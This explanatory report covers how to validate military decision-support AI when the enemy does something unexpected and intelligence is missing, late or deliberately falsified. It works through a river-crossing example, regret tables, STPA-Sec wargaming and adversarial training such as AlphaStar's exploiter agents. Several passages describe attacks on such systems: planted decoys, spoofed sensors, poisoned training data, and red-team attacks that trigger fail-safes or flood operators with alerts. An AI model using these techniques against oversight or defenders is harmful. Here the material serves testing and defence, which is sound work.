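# Validating military decision-support AI when the enemy surprises it and its intelligence is degraded

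## What these systems do, and how surprise and bad intelligence defeat them

A military decision-support system is software that processes information and offers assessments or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, when it relied on intricate hand-built decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Newer systems learn patterns from large datasets. They combine reports from many sensors, predict the enemy's next moves and recommend a course of action, which is a candidate plan for a mission that states who does what, where, when and with which forces. A commander then accepts, changes or rejects the plan.

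Such advice can fail in two ways that are likely in war. The first is adversary surprise, in which the enemy acts in a way that the system's training, rules or planners did not anticipate. The second is degraded input, in which sensor and intelligence data may be missing, late, noisy, contradictory or deliberately false. Replaying well-understood scenarios with clean data does not test how the system handles either problem.

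### One recommendation, from sensor to decision

Suppose a brigade holds a river line with two bridges. A drone films camouflaged vehicles near the northern bridge, a listening post intercepts radio traffic from the same woods, and a patrol reports engine noise. Fusion software matches the three reports and combines them into a single map entry showing one tank company in the northern woods, with a confidence figure beside it. Palantir's MetaConstellation does similar matching on a much larger scale. According to the company's account, which Wood and colleagues summarise, it draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Computer-vision models follow objects in the images, language-processing models extract locations and intentions from text, and operators can write rules that trigger an alert.

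The system then uses the map to predict what the enemy will do. Armies call this procedure intelligence preparation of the battlefield. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides it into four steps: evaluate the battlespace, analyse it, assess the enemy's capabilities, and work out the enemy's likely courses of action. In the river example, the system might predict that the enemy will probably attack over the northern bridge within a day.

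The staff then plans its own side's moves. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how a US Army division does this. The commander typically sketches at least three courses of action. Three or four staff officers then spend two to eight hours expanding the sketches into hundreds of supporting tasks and playing them against the enemy's most likely or most dangerous course of action, a step the military calls wargaming. The commander compares the results and chooses. In a use case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, software does much of this work. Analysts receive a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and sources, ask for strike options, and get a revised set when the target prepares to move.

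Each step takes the previous step's output more or less as fact. If the vehicles in the northern woods are decoys, the map is wrong, the predicted attack is wrong, and all three courses of action may defend the wrong bridge, even if they are ranked flawlessly. Park and colleagues warn in general terms that manoeuvre plans built on an inaccurate picture of the enemy may miss their objectives and expose troops to greater risk. A ranked list also makes the error harder to notice, because the commander compares the options with one another and none of them covers the southern bridge. Rosen and Anderson-Samways refer to this problem when they argue that such systems structure the decision before the human takes part in it.

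### Where each kind of system gets its enemy

Developers build these systems in several ways, and the designs differ most usefully in the source of the enemy against which they plan.

A rule-based aid applies rules written by experts. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, turns a commander's sketch into a plan of up to 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop, according to Kott and colleagues, who built it. The user can enter the enemy's likely moves, and CADET's rules add others in a chain of action, reaction and counteraction. For instance, when one friendly unit passes through another's lines, one rule adds fire on it from any enemy artillery in range, and another assigns friendly guns to fire back. The chain stops there because the developers found that longer chains added detail without making the plan more useful. In a trial on five brigade scenarios,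 a CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, against an estimated 16 for a human staff. But the plan cannot include an enemy move that is neither in the rules nor entered by the user.

Simulation-based planners run candidate plans through a computer model of combat and keep the ones that score well. SCEPTER, a program of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, searches simulated engagements in this way for novel and surprising courses of action. Program manager Aaron Kofford told Breaking Defense (2023) that the first "E" in the acronym stands for "engine", a reference to chess engines. The comparison should worry testers a little, because a combat simulation contains only the moves its builders coded or allowed, whereas a chess engine contains every legal move. Another DARPA effort, DISCORD, uses simulation to produce a portfolio of diverse strategies instead of a single best one,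 partly so that an adversary cannot predict them.

A learned game-playing agent acquires its rules through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game repeatedly and shifts towards the choices that earned reward. Wood and colleagues report that the German firm Helsing used this method for Centaur, its air-combat software, and gave Centaur control of a Saab Gripen E fighter, with a human supervisor on board, against a second Gripen flown by a pilot. Centaur flies the aircraft, so it is not strictly decision support, but the same training can produce an agent that suggests moves to a planner. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) mentions a NATO research team that is investigating reinforcement learning for decision support. Such an agent learns to fight only the opponents it meets in training.

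Language-model assistants draft plans in prose. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which takes a mission as text or images, draws on military doctrine placed in the model's prompt, and returns courses of action within seconds. Its picture of the enemy comes from that doctrine and the underlying model's training data. Armed forces are already trying such tools. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for planning and adversary analysis, and Thunderforge, a planning platform that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe have piloted. Anthropic's Claude reportedly runs inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that US forces have most recently used decision-support systems in Iran. Probasco and colleagues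 stress a hazard particular to language models, which can produce confidently worded falsehoods and invented reasons that fit what the user already expects.

### Four kinds of surprise

*Coping with Surprise in Great Power Conflicts* (2018), a study by retired Marine colonel Mark Cancian for the Washington research institute CSIS, sorts surprise into strategic, technological, doctrinal, and political or diplomatic. In an article drawn from the study, *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, Cancian (2018) defines surprise as events so different from the victim's expectations that opponents gain a major advantage. Nagy (2022), a US Navy engineer who proposes a nine-stage process for making recommendation software trustworthy, finds this definition too broad for a program that measures individual pieces of data. In *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*, Nagy says an algorithm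 can go wrong through one wholly unexpected event or through many small deviations that add up until they exceed its tolerance. Small deviations are harder to test for because no single input looks alarming.

A strategic surprise is an attack that comes at an unexpected place or time, or for a reason the victim thought absurd. In 1941 Americans expected war with Japan, but not an attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1950 they saw that China could intervene in Korea, but General MacArthur's staff dismissed the idea as irrational. In cases like these, a model's inputs may look ordinary because known units are using known weapons. The model fails because it assigns the move too low a probability. American planners regarded a direct Japanese attack as suicidal, so a program that used their payoff estimates to score Japan's options would have ranked Pearl Harbor near the bottom.

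Technological surprise invalidates the tables of range, speed and kill probability that combat simulations use. The Japanese Zero was one such surprise, and it helped Japan dominate the air for about a year. The tables can also be wrong about one's own equipment. American torpedoes in the Second World War ran too deep and failed to detonate, and the submarine force took years to acknowledge and fix the defects. A planning tool that relied on the torpedo's specified performance would have kept recommending attacks with a weapon that often did not work.

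In doctrinal surprise, a system's tables may be right even though the pattern of enemy behaviour it expects is wrong. Cancian's example is the German blitzkrieg, which combined tanks, radios, aircraft and motorised infantry in a new way against France, which had more and better tanks. Nagy cites Azerbaijan's use of armed drones against Armenia in 2020. Image-recognition software could correctly identify every vehicle in such a force while the rules for predicting a formation's next move failed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an equivalent fault in training, where a system rewarded for decisions that fit existing doctrine may perform poorly against irregular tactics.

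A military's own doctrine can also be wrong. In 1943 the US Eighth Air Force sent heavily armed bombers out without fighter escort, believing they could reach their targets, until its losses forced it to stop. Few institutions volunteer information about such flaws. Former Pentagon official Christine Wormuth recalled senior officials who did not want to hear about shortfalls in a proposed war plan (Breaking Defense, 2018). A system that learns from such plans will also learn their omissions.

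Political or diplomatic surprise may never show up in the sensor data. Italy was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, refused to fight beside them, and joined the other side a year later. If a planning model treats the list of friendly forces and available bases as fixed and an ally closes its airfields, the recommended plan becomes impossible even though every observation is still accurate.

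### Five ways for inputs to go bad

Missing data are normal. Friendly units with poor communications may fail to report their positions, and the enemy hides its most valuable equipment. The Royal Australian Air Force expects AI to work with communications that it describes as "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited." An empty square on the map can mean that no enemy is there or that no sensor has covered it. A program that stores both as the same blank treats unobserved areas as free of enemy forces.

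A report that was accurate when sent may be wrong by the time it arrives. A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour may be 60 kilometres from its reported position two hours later. Waiting for fresher data is also risky. Probasco and colleagues cite Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander should decide with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information, because decisions that wait for more tend to come too late.

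Noise scatters reports around the truth. Combining more reports usually cancels out some of the noise if their errors are independent, but often they are not. Probasco and colleagues warn that a single sensor can flood the data stream for one area and lead both people and computers to give that sensor too much weight. Contradictory reports need different treatment. If radar places the column north of a lake and a prisoner places it south, averaging the two reports would place it in the lake, where neither source reported it.

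Planted data, such as decoys, spoofed sensor signals and staged radio traffic, are deliberately false. They all support the same false conclusion, so collecting more of them makes a naive system more confident and more wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that an adversary can corrupt a model's training data long before any battle, and that the resulting faults are difficult to detect.

An enemy planning a surprise has good reason to spoil the intelligence first. At the river, the enemy parks decoys by the northern bridge, keeps one radio net transmitting in the woods, jams the drones over the southern bank and crosses there. Within the same hour, the brigade's system receives planted reports from the north, loses reports from the south and faces an attack it had ranked as unlikely. Sometimes an enemy can hide an attack without false data. Cancian notes that Russia frequently holds "snap"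 exercises near the Baltic states, which could hide preparations for an attack. Sensors would report the troop movements accurately, but a model trained on years of harmless exercises would rate them low risk.

### Distribution shift

Surprise and degraded inputs cause what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained on overhead images of flooded buildings in Houston, which would not necessarily perform well on images from Germany or Russia. Models that forecast shopping and traffic began to fail for the same reason in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

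A little notation separates the two military cases. Let r stand for the reports, s for a possible true situation on the ground, and m for the enemy's next move. If the reports bear on the next move only through what they reveal about the situation, then the probability of a move given the reports is

P(m | r) = Σₛ P(m | s) × P(s | r)

where the sum runs over all possible situations. Surprise changes the first factor: the same forces in the same places now do something else. Degraded inputs change the second, because the same reports now correspond to a different situation. A model that goes on using the values it learned in training will be wrong in either case. Deception is worse than the two added together. An enemy who chooses the false reports and the real move as a pair breaks the assumption behind the formula, and a report of tanks massing in the north becomes evidence for an attack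 in the south.

A wrong prediction does not by itself prove a shift, because some uncertainty about where an enemy will move remains however good the model and the data are. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting such a move to guessing an opponent's hand in rock, paper, scissors.

### Why a high score on familiar scenarios is weak evidence

Engineers verify a finished system by checking whether developers built it as specified, and validate it by checking whether it is fit for its intended use. A system can pass the first check and fail the second. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few tactical or operational combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Many of the simulations in which developers train and test newer systems have the same weakness.

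An average score hides rare failures. If 4 of 200 test scenarios contain a real surprise, a system that fails all 4 and passes the rest scores 98 per cent. The choice of judges can also hide failures. Nine Army and Marine officers graded CADET's plans, only on paper, and the plans compared favourably with those of human staffs. Before the trial, some planners had objected that a computer's plan would be simplistic and easy for the enemy to predict. Officers who share the doctrine in CADET's rules cannot easily judge whether that is true, and an opponent trying to exploit the plan would be a better test.

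DARPA's RAID program, which predicted enemy movements in city fighting and recommended responses, came closer to a proper test. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports its first two experiments. The specification required predictions at least 30 minutes ahead, delivered within 300 seconds. RAID took 120 seconds on average and 300 at most, which is a verification result. For validation, the same commander fought each scenario twice, once with RAID and once with four expert staff officers, against five experienced players who controlled the insurgents and could use any tactics. RAID's side scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. In the second experiment it averaged 75.5 against the staff's 72.3, a slight lead given a standard deviation of 10 points over nine pairs. RAID predicted where the enemy would go clearly better than the staff did, with about half their average error.

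These games allowed some surprise because the players had freedom in how they fought, but they did not include bad intelligence. Both sides had complete and accurate information about the location, strength and movement of all forces, "much like a chess game", as Ownby and Kott put it. Because nothing was hidden, RAID's deception module could look only for feints. It detected four of the nine that the enemy players attempted, while the human staff detected three. The experiments therefore support RAID for a battle in which every unit is visible, but do not show how it performs when most units are hidden. For the next phase, DARPA planned to cut initial knowledge of the forces' positions to about 25 per cent, restrict updates during the fight and add communication delays.

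## Defining a sound recommendation and the conditions it must survive

A sound recommendation makes the best use of what the system could have known when it gave the advice. Its soundness doesn't depend on whether the plan succeeded, since both good and bad plans can win or lose.

In an invented case, a brigade must choose between attacking in the north, attacking in the south, and holding its line while it sends out scouts. The right choice depends on whether the enemy's reserve, the troops it keeps back to reinforce a threatened sector, is in the north, in the south, or somewhere the planners did not expect. The table gives each plan a mission value from 0 to 100, with the frequency of each reserve position in brackets.

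| Plan | Reserve north (0.40) | Reserve south (0.45) | Reserve somewhere unexpected (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Attack south | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Hold and scout | 55 | 55 | 50 |

Attacking north averages 50 points, the lowest of the three plans, while holding averages 54.25, the highest. But in 45 per cent of battles the reserve is in the south, and attacking north scores 90, more than either other plan would have. An evaluator who saw one such battle would probably praise the recommendation to attack north.

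People judge decisions by their outcomes even when they have all the relevant facts. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The sample was very small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending, and found gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who thought that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64. Telling military judges to ignore the result is therefore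 unlikely to be enough, so they should grade the recommendation before they learn how the battle ended.

Baron and Hershey still accept outcomes as evidence when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result then suggests a bad decision. This exception matters less for software, because developers can log every input and replay it. An evaluator can also learn the true odds from the outcomes of a long series of similar decisions. In the brigade's case, that would take nearly 300 battles with each plan before the 4.25-point gap between holding and attacking north reached twice its standard error.

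### Four yardsticks

Evaluators most often use simulation in place of real battles. They run the recommended plan through a combat model many times and average the results. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) outlines software that would predict the success of each course of action during a battle, including its second- and third-order effects. An evaluator could use similar software to grade another system's plans. Averaging removes most of the luck but none of the simulator's errors. If the simulator's builders never thought of the unexpected position, the frequencies of the other two rise to about 0.47 and 0.53. Attacking north then averages 57.1 against 55 for holding, so the worst plan in the original table ranks first. Holding ranks first again only once unexpected positions make up about 5 per cent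 of the simulated battles. A planner trained in the same simulator would make the same error and pass the test.

Expert rubrics replace the simulator with a list of criteria that judges apply to the plan itself. The WARBENCH benchmark uses one, and so did the US Air Force in DASH 3, a 2025 experiment in which software teams and military operators produced battle plans. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports that the best machine-generated plans reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity", while only 48 per cent of the human plans passed. The machines took under a minute and the people about 19 minutes. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage because it sets their best results against typical human ones. A plan is viable if the force can carry it out, given its fuel, routes and timing. Rubrics that test for this are good at catching impossible plans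 but poor at ranking the rest. All three of the brigade's plans could be viable and tactically valid, in which case such a rubric would give each of them full marks, including the northern attack.

Evaluators can also count how often a system chooses what experienced officers would choose. Agreement is easy to measure and needs no simulator, but this method treats the officers' habits as the right answer. Rector, a US Army major, found that the planning process taught in Army schools often rests on one predicted enemy action. In the table, the reserve is most likely to be in the south, and the best reply is to attack north. Officers who plan against the most likely enemy action would therefore always agree with a system that always attacks north. High agreement would show only that both had ignored the other 55 per cent of cases. A system that correctly advised holding would be marked wrong.

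Regret is the gap between what a plan achieved and what the best available plan would have achieved. Unlike a rubric, it measures how much worse an error made the outcome, and unlike agreement with experts, it can show that a system did better than they did. Calculating it requires a value for every cell in the table, including those for plans that nobody chose. These values come from simulators or judgement, so regret is only as reliable as its source. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, concedes that most staffs find it hard to agree on what each clash of plans would achieve. Regret is still the best basis for testing under surprise and bad intelligence, because a small change allows it to separate harm caused by missing information from harm caused by poor advice.

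### Missing information and avoidable loss

The averages for the brigade are as follows.

Attack north: 0.40 × 20 + 0.45 × 90 + 0.15 × 10 = 50

Attack south: 0.40 × 80 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.15 × 40 = 51.5

Hold and scout: 0.40 × 55 + 0.45 × 55 + 0.15 × 50 = 54.25

If perfect intelligence revealed the reserve's position before each battle, the brigade could pick the best plan every time. It would attack south when the reserve was north, attack north when it was south, and hold when it was anywhere else:

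Perfect intelligence: 0.40 × 80 + 0.45 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 80

A system that always recommends attacking north falls 30 points short of this. An adviser who knows only the frequencies can average at most 54.25, so missing information accounts for 25.75 of those points. The other 4.25 are avoidable loss, the gap between the system's recommendation and the best one possible with the same inputs, and only better software or a better adviser could recover them.

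The 25.75 points are also the value of perfect information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. Avoidable loss measures how far a real adviser falls short of that optimal use. The standard for comparison is the rational benchmark from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who perceives the available information perfectly and chooses the best action.

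The distinction becomes useful when inputs degrade. Suppose the brigade has a drone that reports the reserve as either north or south. The report is right four times in five when the reserve is in one of those places, and is equally likely to give either answer when the reserve is elsewhere. The best policy is to attack on the side away from the reported reserve. This averages 66.05, so the drone raises the best achievable average by 11.80 points. A system that ignores the drone and always attacks north still averages 50, but its avoidable loss grows to 16.05 because it now also fails to use the drone's reports.

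If the enemy jams the drone until its reports are no better than coin flips, a system that keeps following them averages 50.75, a fall of 15.30 points. No software could have prevented 11.80 points of that fall, because the information was gone. The other 3.50 are avoidable loss, because the system should have stopped following the drone and held. A tester who looked only at the scores might blame the software for the whole fall.

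That last figure counts as avoidable only if the system had some way to tell that the drone was unreliable, such as a jamming alarm, a run of implausible reports, or at least a known rate of jamming. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make the general point in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can attribute a loss to a decision-maker's bias only if the experiment supplied the information a rational agent would need to find the right answer. Of 39 studies that claimed to find bias in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 supplied that information in at least one of their test conditions. Military testers can easily repeat the mistake by planting a deception the system has no way to detect and then faulting the system for accepting it. The test plan has to state what the system receives, what it may assume about the reliability of each source,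 and what the mission values are.

If commanders disagree about those values, testers can calculate avoidable loss under several plausible tables, such as one that puts more weight on casualties and another that puts more weight on time. If the loss stays small under all of them, the disagreement does not matter for the test. Otherwise, the commander has to settle which values to use before anyone can grade the software.

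### When average, worst case and regret disagree

Average value relies on frequencies, and the frequency of surprise is the number for which planners have the least evidence. Two other rules do without frequencies. The worst-case rule, or maximin, looks at the lowest value in each plan's row and picks the plan whose lowest value is highest. The minimax regret rule works from a second table. In each column of the original, the planner subtracts every value from the best value in that column:

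| Plan | Regret, reserve north | Regret, reserve south | Regret, unexpected | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Attack south | 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Hold and scout | 25 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The planner then chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) attributes the rule to Savage, reports that analysts at the RAND Corporation often use it, and recommends it for elected officials who may have to justify a decision afterwards. The rule therefore suits settings where outcome bias is common.

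In the original case, holding is the best option under all three rules because it has the highest average, the highest minimum (50, against 10 and 30) and the smallest maximum regret. Small changes to the case are enough to make the rules lead to different choices.

| Case | Highest average | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | Hold (54.25) | Hold (50) | Hold (35) |
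| Reserve is south in 75% of battles and north in 10% | Attack north (71) | Hold (50) | Hold (35) |
| Same frequencies, and the southern attack scores 60 instead of 30 against a southern reserve | Attack north (71) | Hold (50) | Attack south (30) |

In the second case only the frequencies have changed, so only the choice based on average score can change. It switches to the northern attack once the reserve is in the south in more than about 51 per cent of battles, if unexpected positions stay at 15 per cent. In the third case the southern attack now never falls more than 30 points short of the best plan, so minimax regret favours it. The worst-case rule still favours holding, because it counts only the 40 points the southern attack earns against an unexpected reserve, not the 80 it earns elsewhere.

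Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change the recommendation under minimax regret. Suppose the staff in the third case adds a raid worth 90 if the reserve is in an unexpected place and 0 otherwise. Nobody would choose the raid, which has a maximum regret of 90, but it raises the best payoff in the last column, against which regret is measured. The southern attack's maximum regret rises to 50 and holding's only to 40, so the recommendation switches from attacking south to holding. Software that generates dozens of candidate plans could trigger such switches often, so testers should check whether adding a useless plan changes the advice.

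*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared rules of this kind when the opponent is nature, which has no stake in the outcome. An enemy does, and if it learns that a system always attacks north, it will stop putting its reserve in the south 45 per cent of the time and put it where the attack scores 10. The best reason for the worst-case rule is that the enemy's behaviour can change in response to the advice, so frequencies from past battles may not hold. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) found the same caution in US doctrine, which told commanders to choose the course with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was capable of doing.

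This caution can be a serious disadvantage. Cantwell points out that armies seldom have enough troops to cover everything an enemy could do and still concentrate against it. He applies the worst-case rule to the German position before the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, ranking the 24 combinations of four German and six Russian plans from 1 (worst for Germany) to 24 (best). Withdrawing to defend the Vistula never scores below 9, so the rule selects it. In his table, the withdrawal also beats an attack in the south whatever the Russians do. The Germans instead attacked in the south and destroyed a Russian army. One victory isn't enough to tell whether they were lucky or Cantwell's ranks were wrong. He notes that the ranks leave out politics, which made a withdrawal very unwelcome in Berlin.

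Ranks give the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. Order is enough for the worst-case rule, but averages and regrets require a ten-point gap to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. A programme that can only rank outcomes therefore should not report average regret.

For most systems, it makes sense to use average avoidable loss for conditions whose frequencies can be estimated, and to set a separate minimum score for surprise, since an average can hide failures under surprise. The evaluator should fix the rule before the test so that the developer can't pick whichever one makes the system look best.

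### From hazards to test conditions

A test plan needs a list of the conditions that matter. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one systematic way to produce it. Engineers developed STPA to find how interactions between parts of a system can cause accidents. The analyst works backwards from the losses the organisation must prevent to the hazards that could lead to them, the unsafe control actions that could create each hazard, and the scenarios in which someone or something would take those actions. A security version, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate attacks to the scenarios. It is based on the view that accidents and attacks result from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent.

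For the river brigade, the loss might be an enemy breakthrough. One hazard is that the staff commits troops based on a false picture of the enemy. An unsafe control action would be recommending an attack when only one source has located the reserve, or leaving a recommendation on the screen after a new report has contradicted it. The scenarios could include decoys that fool the single source and a broken radio link that cuts off the others. Because the analysis starts from the loss, it covers the software, sensors, communications and operators, while an analysis limited to attacks on the AI model would miss most of these.

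Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested the method at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The system they studied was a drone swarm that guards a base under one human supervisor, so the results apply only partly to planning software. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team, with incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version to design attacks. Both teams named the same four losses, though the blue team put loss of life first and the red team put loss of sensitive information first. The blue team missed one hazard that the red team found, which was a drone becoming uncontrollable.

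Red produced 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant. Blue had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because blue had planned identification tags. Another attack exploited the drones' automatic investigation of ambiguous signals. Red created such signals to draw a drone away from the real threat, and blue had no defence. The teams could not settle by analysis whether printed patterns would hide intruders from the cameras, and marked that attack for practical trials. Blue's careful analysis thus missed about half of the attacks that red thought of, which is a good argument for having both teams. It also means that the hazard list for any real system should be treated as incomplete.

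Testers turn scenarios into factors, the conditions they will vary, and levels, the settings of each factor. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in guidance for Pentagon evaluators, advises them to vary the characteristics of the target, the sensor and the environment. For the brigade's planning system the equivalent list might look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Enemy reserve | north; south; somewhere unexpected |
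| Reports missing | 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent |
| Delay | none; 1 hour; 4 hours |
| Sources | agree; contradict one another |
| False reports | none; random errors; chosen to mislead |

These levels make 216 combinations, and running each 30 times would take 6,480 simulated battles, which is feasible for software but not for exercises with staff officers. Testers who need fewer scenarios can cover every pair of levels with as few as 12, but covering pairs is not enough here. The deception at the river combined planted reports, missing reports and an unexpected move, and a system might cope with any two of these but fail when all three occur together.

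The last row of the table separates random errors from misleading ones because they call for different tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends testing both random changes to the inputs, which indicate how a model copes with ordinary noise, and worst-case changes, which an optimisation procedure selects to do the most damage. It recommends reporting both results even where an enemy is unlikely to tamper with the data, because the worst case exposes weaknesses that averages hide. Where possible, it also prefers tests that change the real world and not just the measurements. Placing decoys in front of a real drone takes more work than deleting entries from a digital map, but it also tests the sensor and the fusion software.

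### Stating the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system has been shown to perform acceptably. It should be stated with both the conditions and the standard of performance. For the brigade, the conditions might be that no more than 25 per cent of reports are missing, no report is more than an hour old, and at least two kinds of sensor cover each sector. The standard might be that average avoidable loss is at most 3 points and that plans average at least 20 points when the reserve is somewhere unexpected. A system that always attacks north fails both limits, with an average avoidable loss of 4.25 points and an average score of 10 when the reserve is somewhere unexpected. The commander's staff should set these numbers, because they reflect how much risk the mission can bear. Raising the minimum score from 20 to 50, for example, would rule out every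 attack in the table.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises the Pentagon to favour models that tolerate larger disturbances before their performance drops below the required standard, even if they do slightly worse on clean data. It allows a more lenient standard for data very different from anything in training. It also asks evaluators to tell operators which conditions they tested, so operators don't have to guess.

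Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that AI models are often brittle near the limits of their competence and that those limits are hard to predict. The Pentagon's usual technology readiness scale can miss this brittleness, because a prototype may earn a high rating in one field demonstration and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. If a system passes with 25 per cent of reports missing and fails with 50 per cent missing, it may already fail at 30 per cent, so its envelope should stop at 25 per cent until someone has tested the levels in between.

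Operators also need to know when they have left the envelope, but they cannot observe all of its conditions. Software can count missing reports and check the time stamps on those that arrive, but it cannot count the planted reports that do real harm, because it does not recognise them as planted. It also cannot predict when the enemy will do something new. The system can warn operators about the conditions it can detect. For the rest, it has to perform acceptably without a warning or rely on indirect signs, such as two sensors that disagree about what is in the same wood.

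Once a trigger fires, designers can have the system keep advising but display which limit it has exceeded, stop ranking plans and list the places where the reserve might be, or abstain and ask for the report with the highest value of information. Browne and Bailey want a fallback in place before fielding. For a planning aid, that usually means staff officers who can still plan by hand and have practised doing so. Testers should score the fallback too. If the system abstains and the brigade holds, the average is 54.25, which is better than the result of following bad advice, but that benefit is lost if the officers attack north out of habit.

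An enemy can also exploit the fallback. In the exercise by Walsh and colleagues, the red team listed attacks that included causing sensor failures to trigger the drones' fail-safes, swamping the operator with alerts, and timing an attack for when the sensors were already degraded. If a planning system abstains whenever half its reports are missing, an enemy with enough jammers can choose when the brigade has to plan without it. The test conditions should include that attack, with the staff planning by hand under time pressure.

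## Training a system for opponents who break the pattern

A learned planner is prepared only for the opponents it faces in training, so its ability to handle surprise depends largely on which opponents its developers choose and how freely those opponents can move.

### Scripted enemies and self-play

The simplest opponent follows a script. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that positions up to 16 platoons among 14 areas near the town of Norrtälje, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ placements. The software simulates 256 widely differing placements, then repeatedly alters and recombines the best. For ten platoons, it simulates only about 4,500. The enemy platoons drive along routes from a 2003 demonstration. They fight any unit in their way and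 carry on if they win, but they never change their route. A search like this can find a very good ambush for that particular advance, but it can't show what happens if the enemy spots the ambush and takes another road. The highest-scoring placements may be the ones that rely most on the enemy keeping to its timetable.

Writing more scripts only prepares the planner for those scripts. In self-play, the planner fights a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The brigade in the previous section shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the brigade can attack only north or south, and the enemy, which wants to minimize the mission value, can put its reserve only north or south. If the brigade attacks north, the enemy learns to put its reserve there. The brigade then learns to attack south, the reserve moves south, and the brigade returns to attacking north. Neither side makes any progress,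 even though each new version beats the last opponent.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, warn that self-play can repeat such cycles indefinitely. One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains each new version against a mixture of all earlier ones. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. The brigade's equilibrium strategy is to attack north 5 times in 12 and south 7 times in 12. This averages 55 points wherever the enemy puts its reserve, so the enemy would gain nothing by learning the odds.

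This protection covers only the moves in the simulator. If the reserve is in the unexpected position from the earlier table, where the two attacks are worth 10 and 40, the same mixture averages 27.5, while holding would have earned 50. Holding earns 55 against the two familiar positions, so training on those positions could not have shown that it was the safer choice.

Self-play can still produce very strong players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent that learned a fog-of-war strategy game without human examples, held the top of the public one-on-one ladder for two months and beat the strongest human players. But a ladder measures strength against people trying to win ordinary games, so a highly ranked player can still have a weakness that nobody has looked for.

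### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Vinyals and colleagues built at DeepMind, trained in a league where some opponents existed only to find weaknesses. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, because random experiments rarely produce a new strategy in StarCraft. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft because it uses them badly, so trial and error steers it away from air power. In a simplified test, AlphaStar's rating was 1,540 with human data and 149 without. Military simulations may have the same problem with doctrinal surprise, since a new way of fighting can perform poorly until someone works out the details.

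After the imitation stage, AlphaStar's main agents fought one another and past members of the league, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Main exploiters fought only the current main agents, searching for any strategy that would beat them. League exploiters searched for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The developers periodically reset the exploiters to make them search in new directions. In the simplified test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Under the standard rating formula, main agents trained with the exploiters would beat those trained without them in about 84 per cent of games.

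The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that this ranking does not directly measure how well an opponent could exploit the system over repeated games, because it played under an anonymous account. In a long war, an enemy would have repeated chances to exploit a military system's weaknesses.

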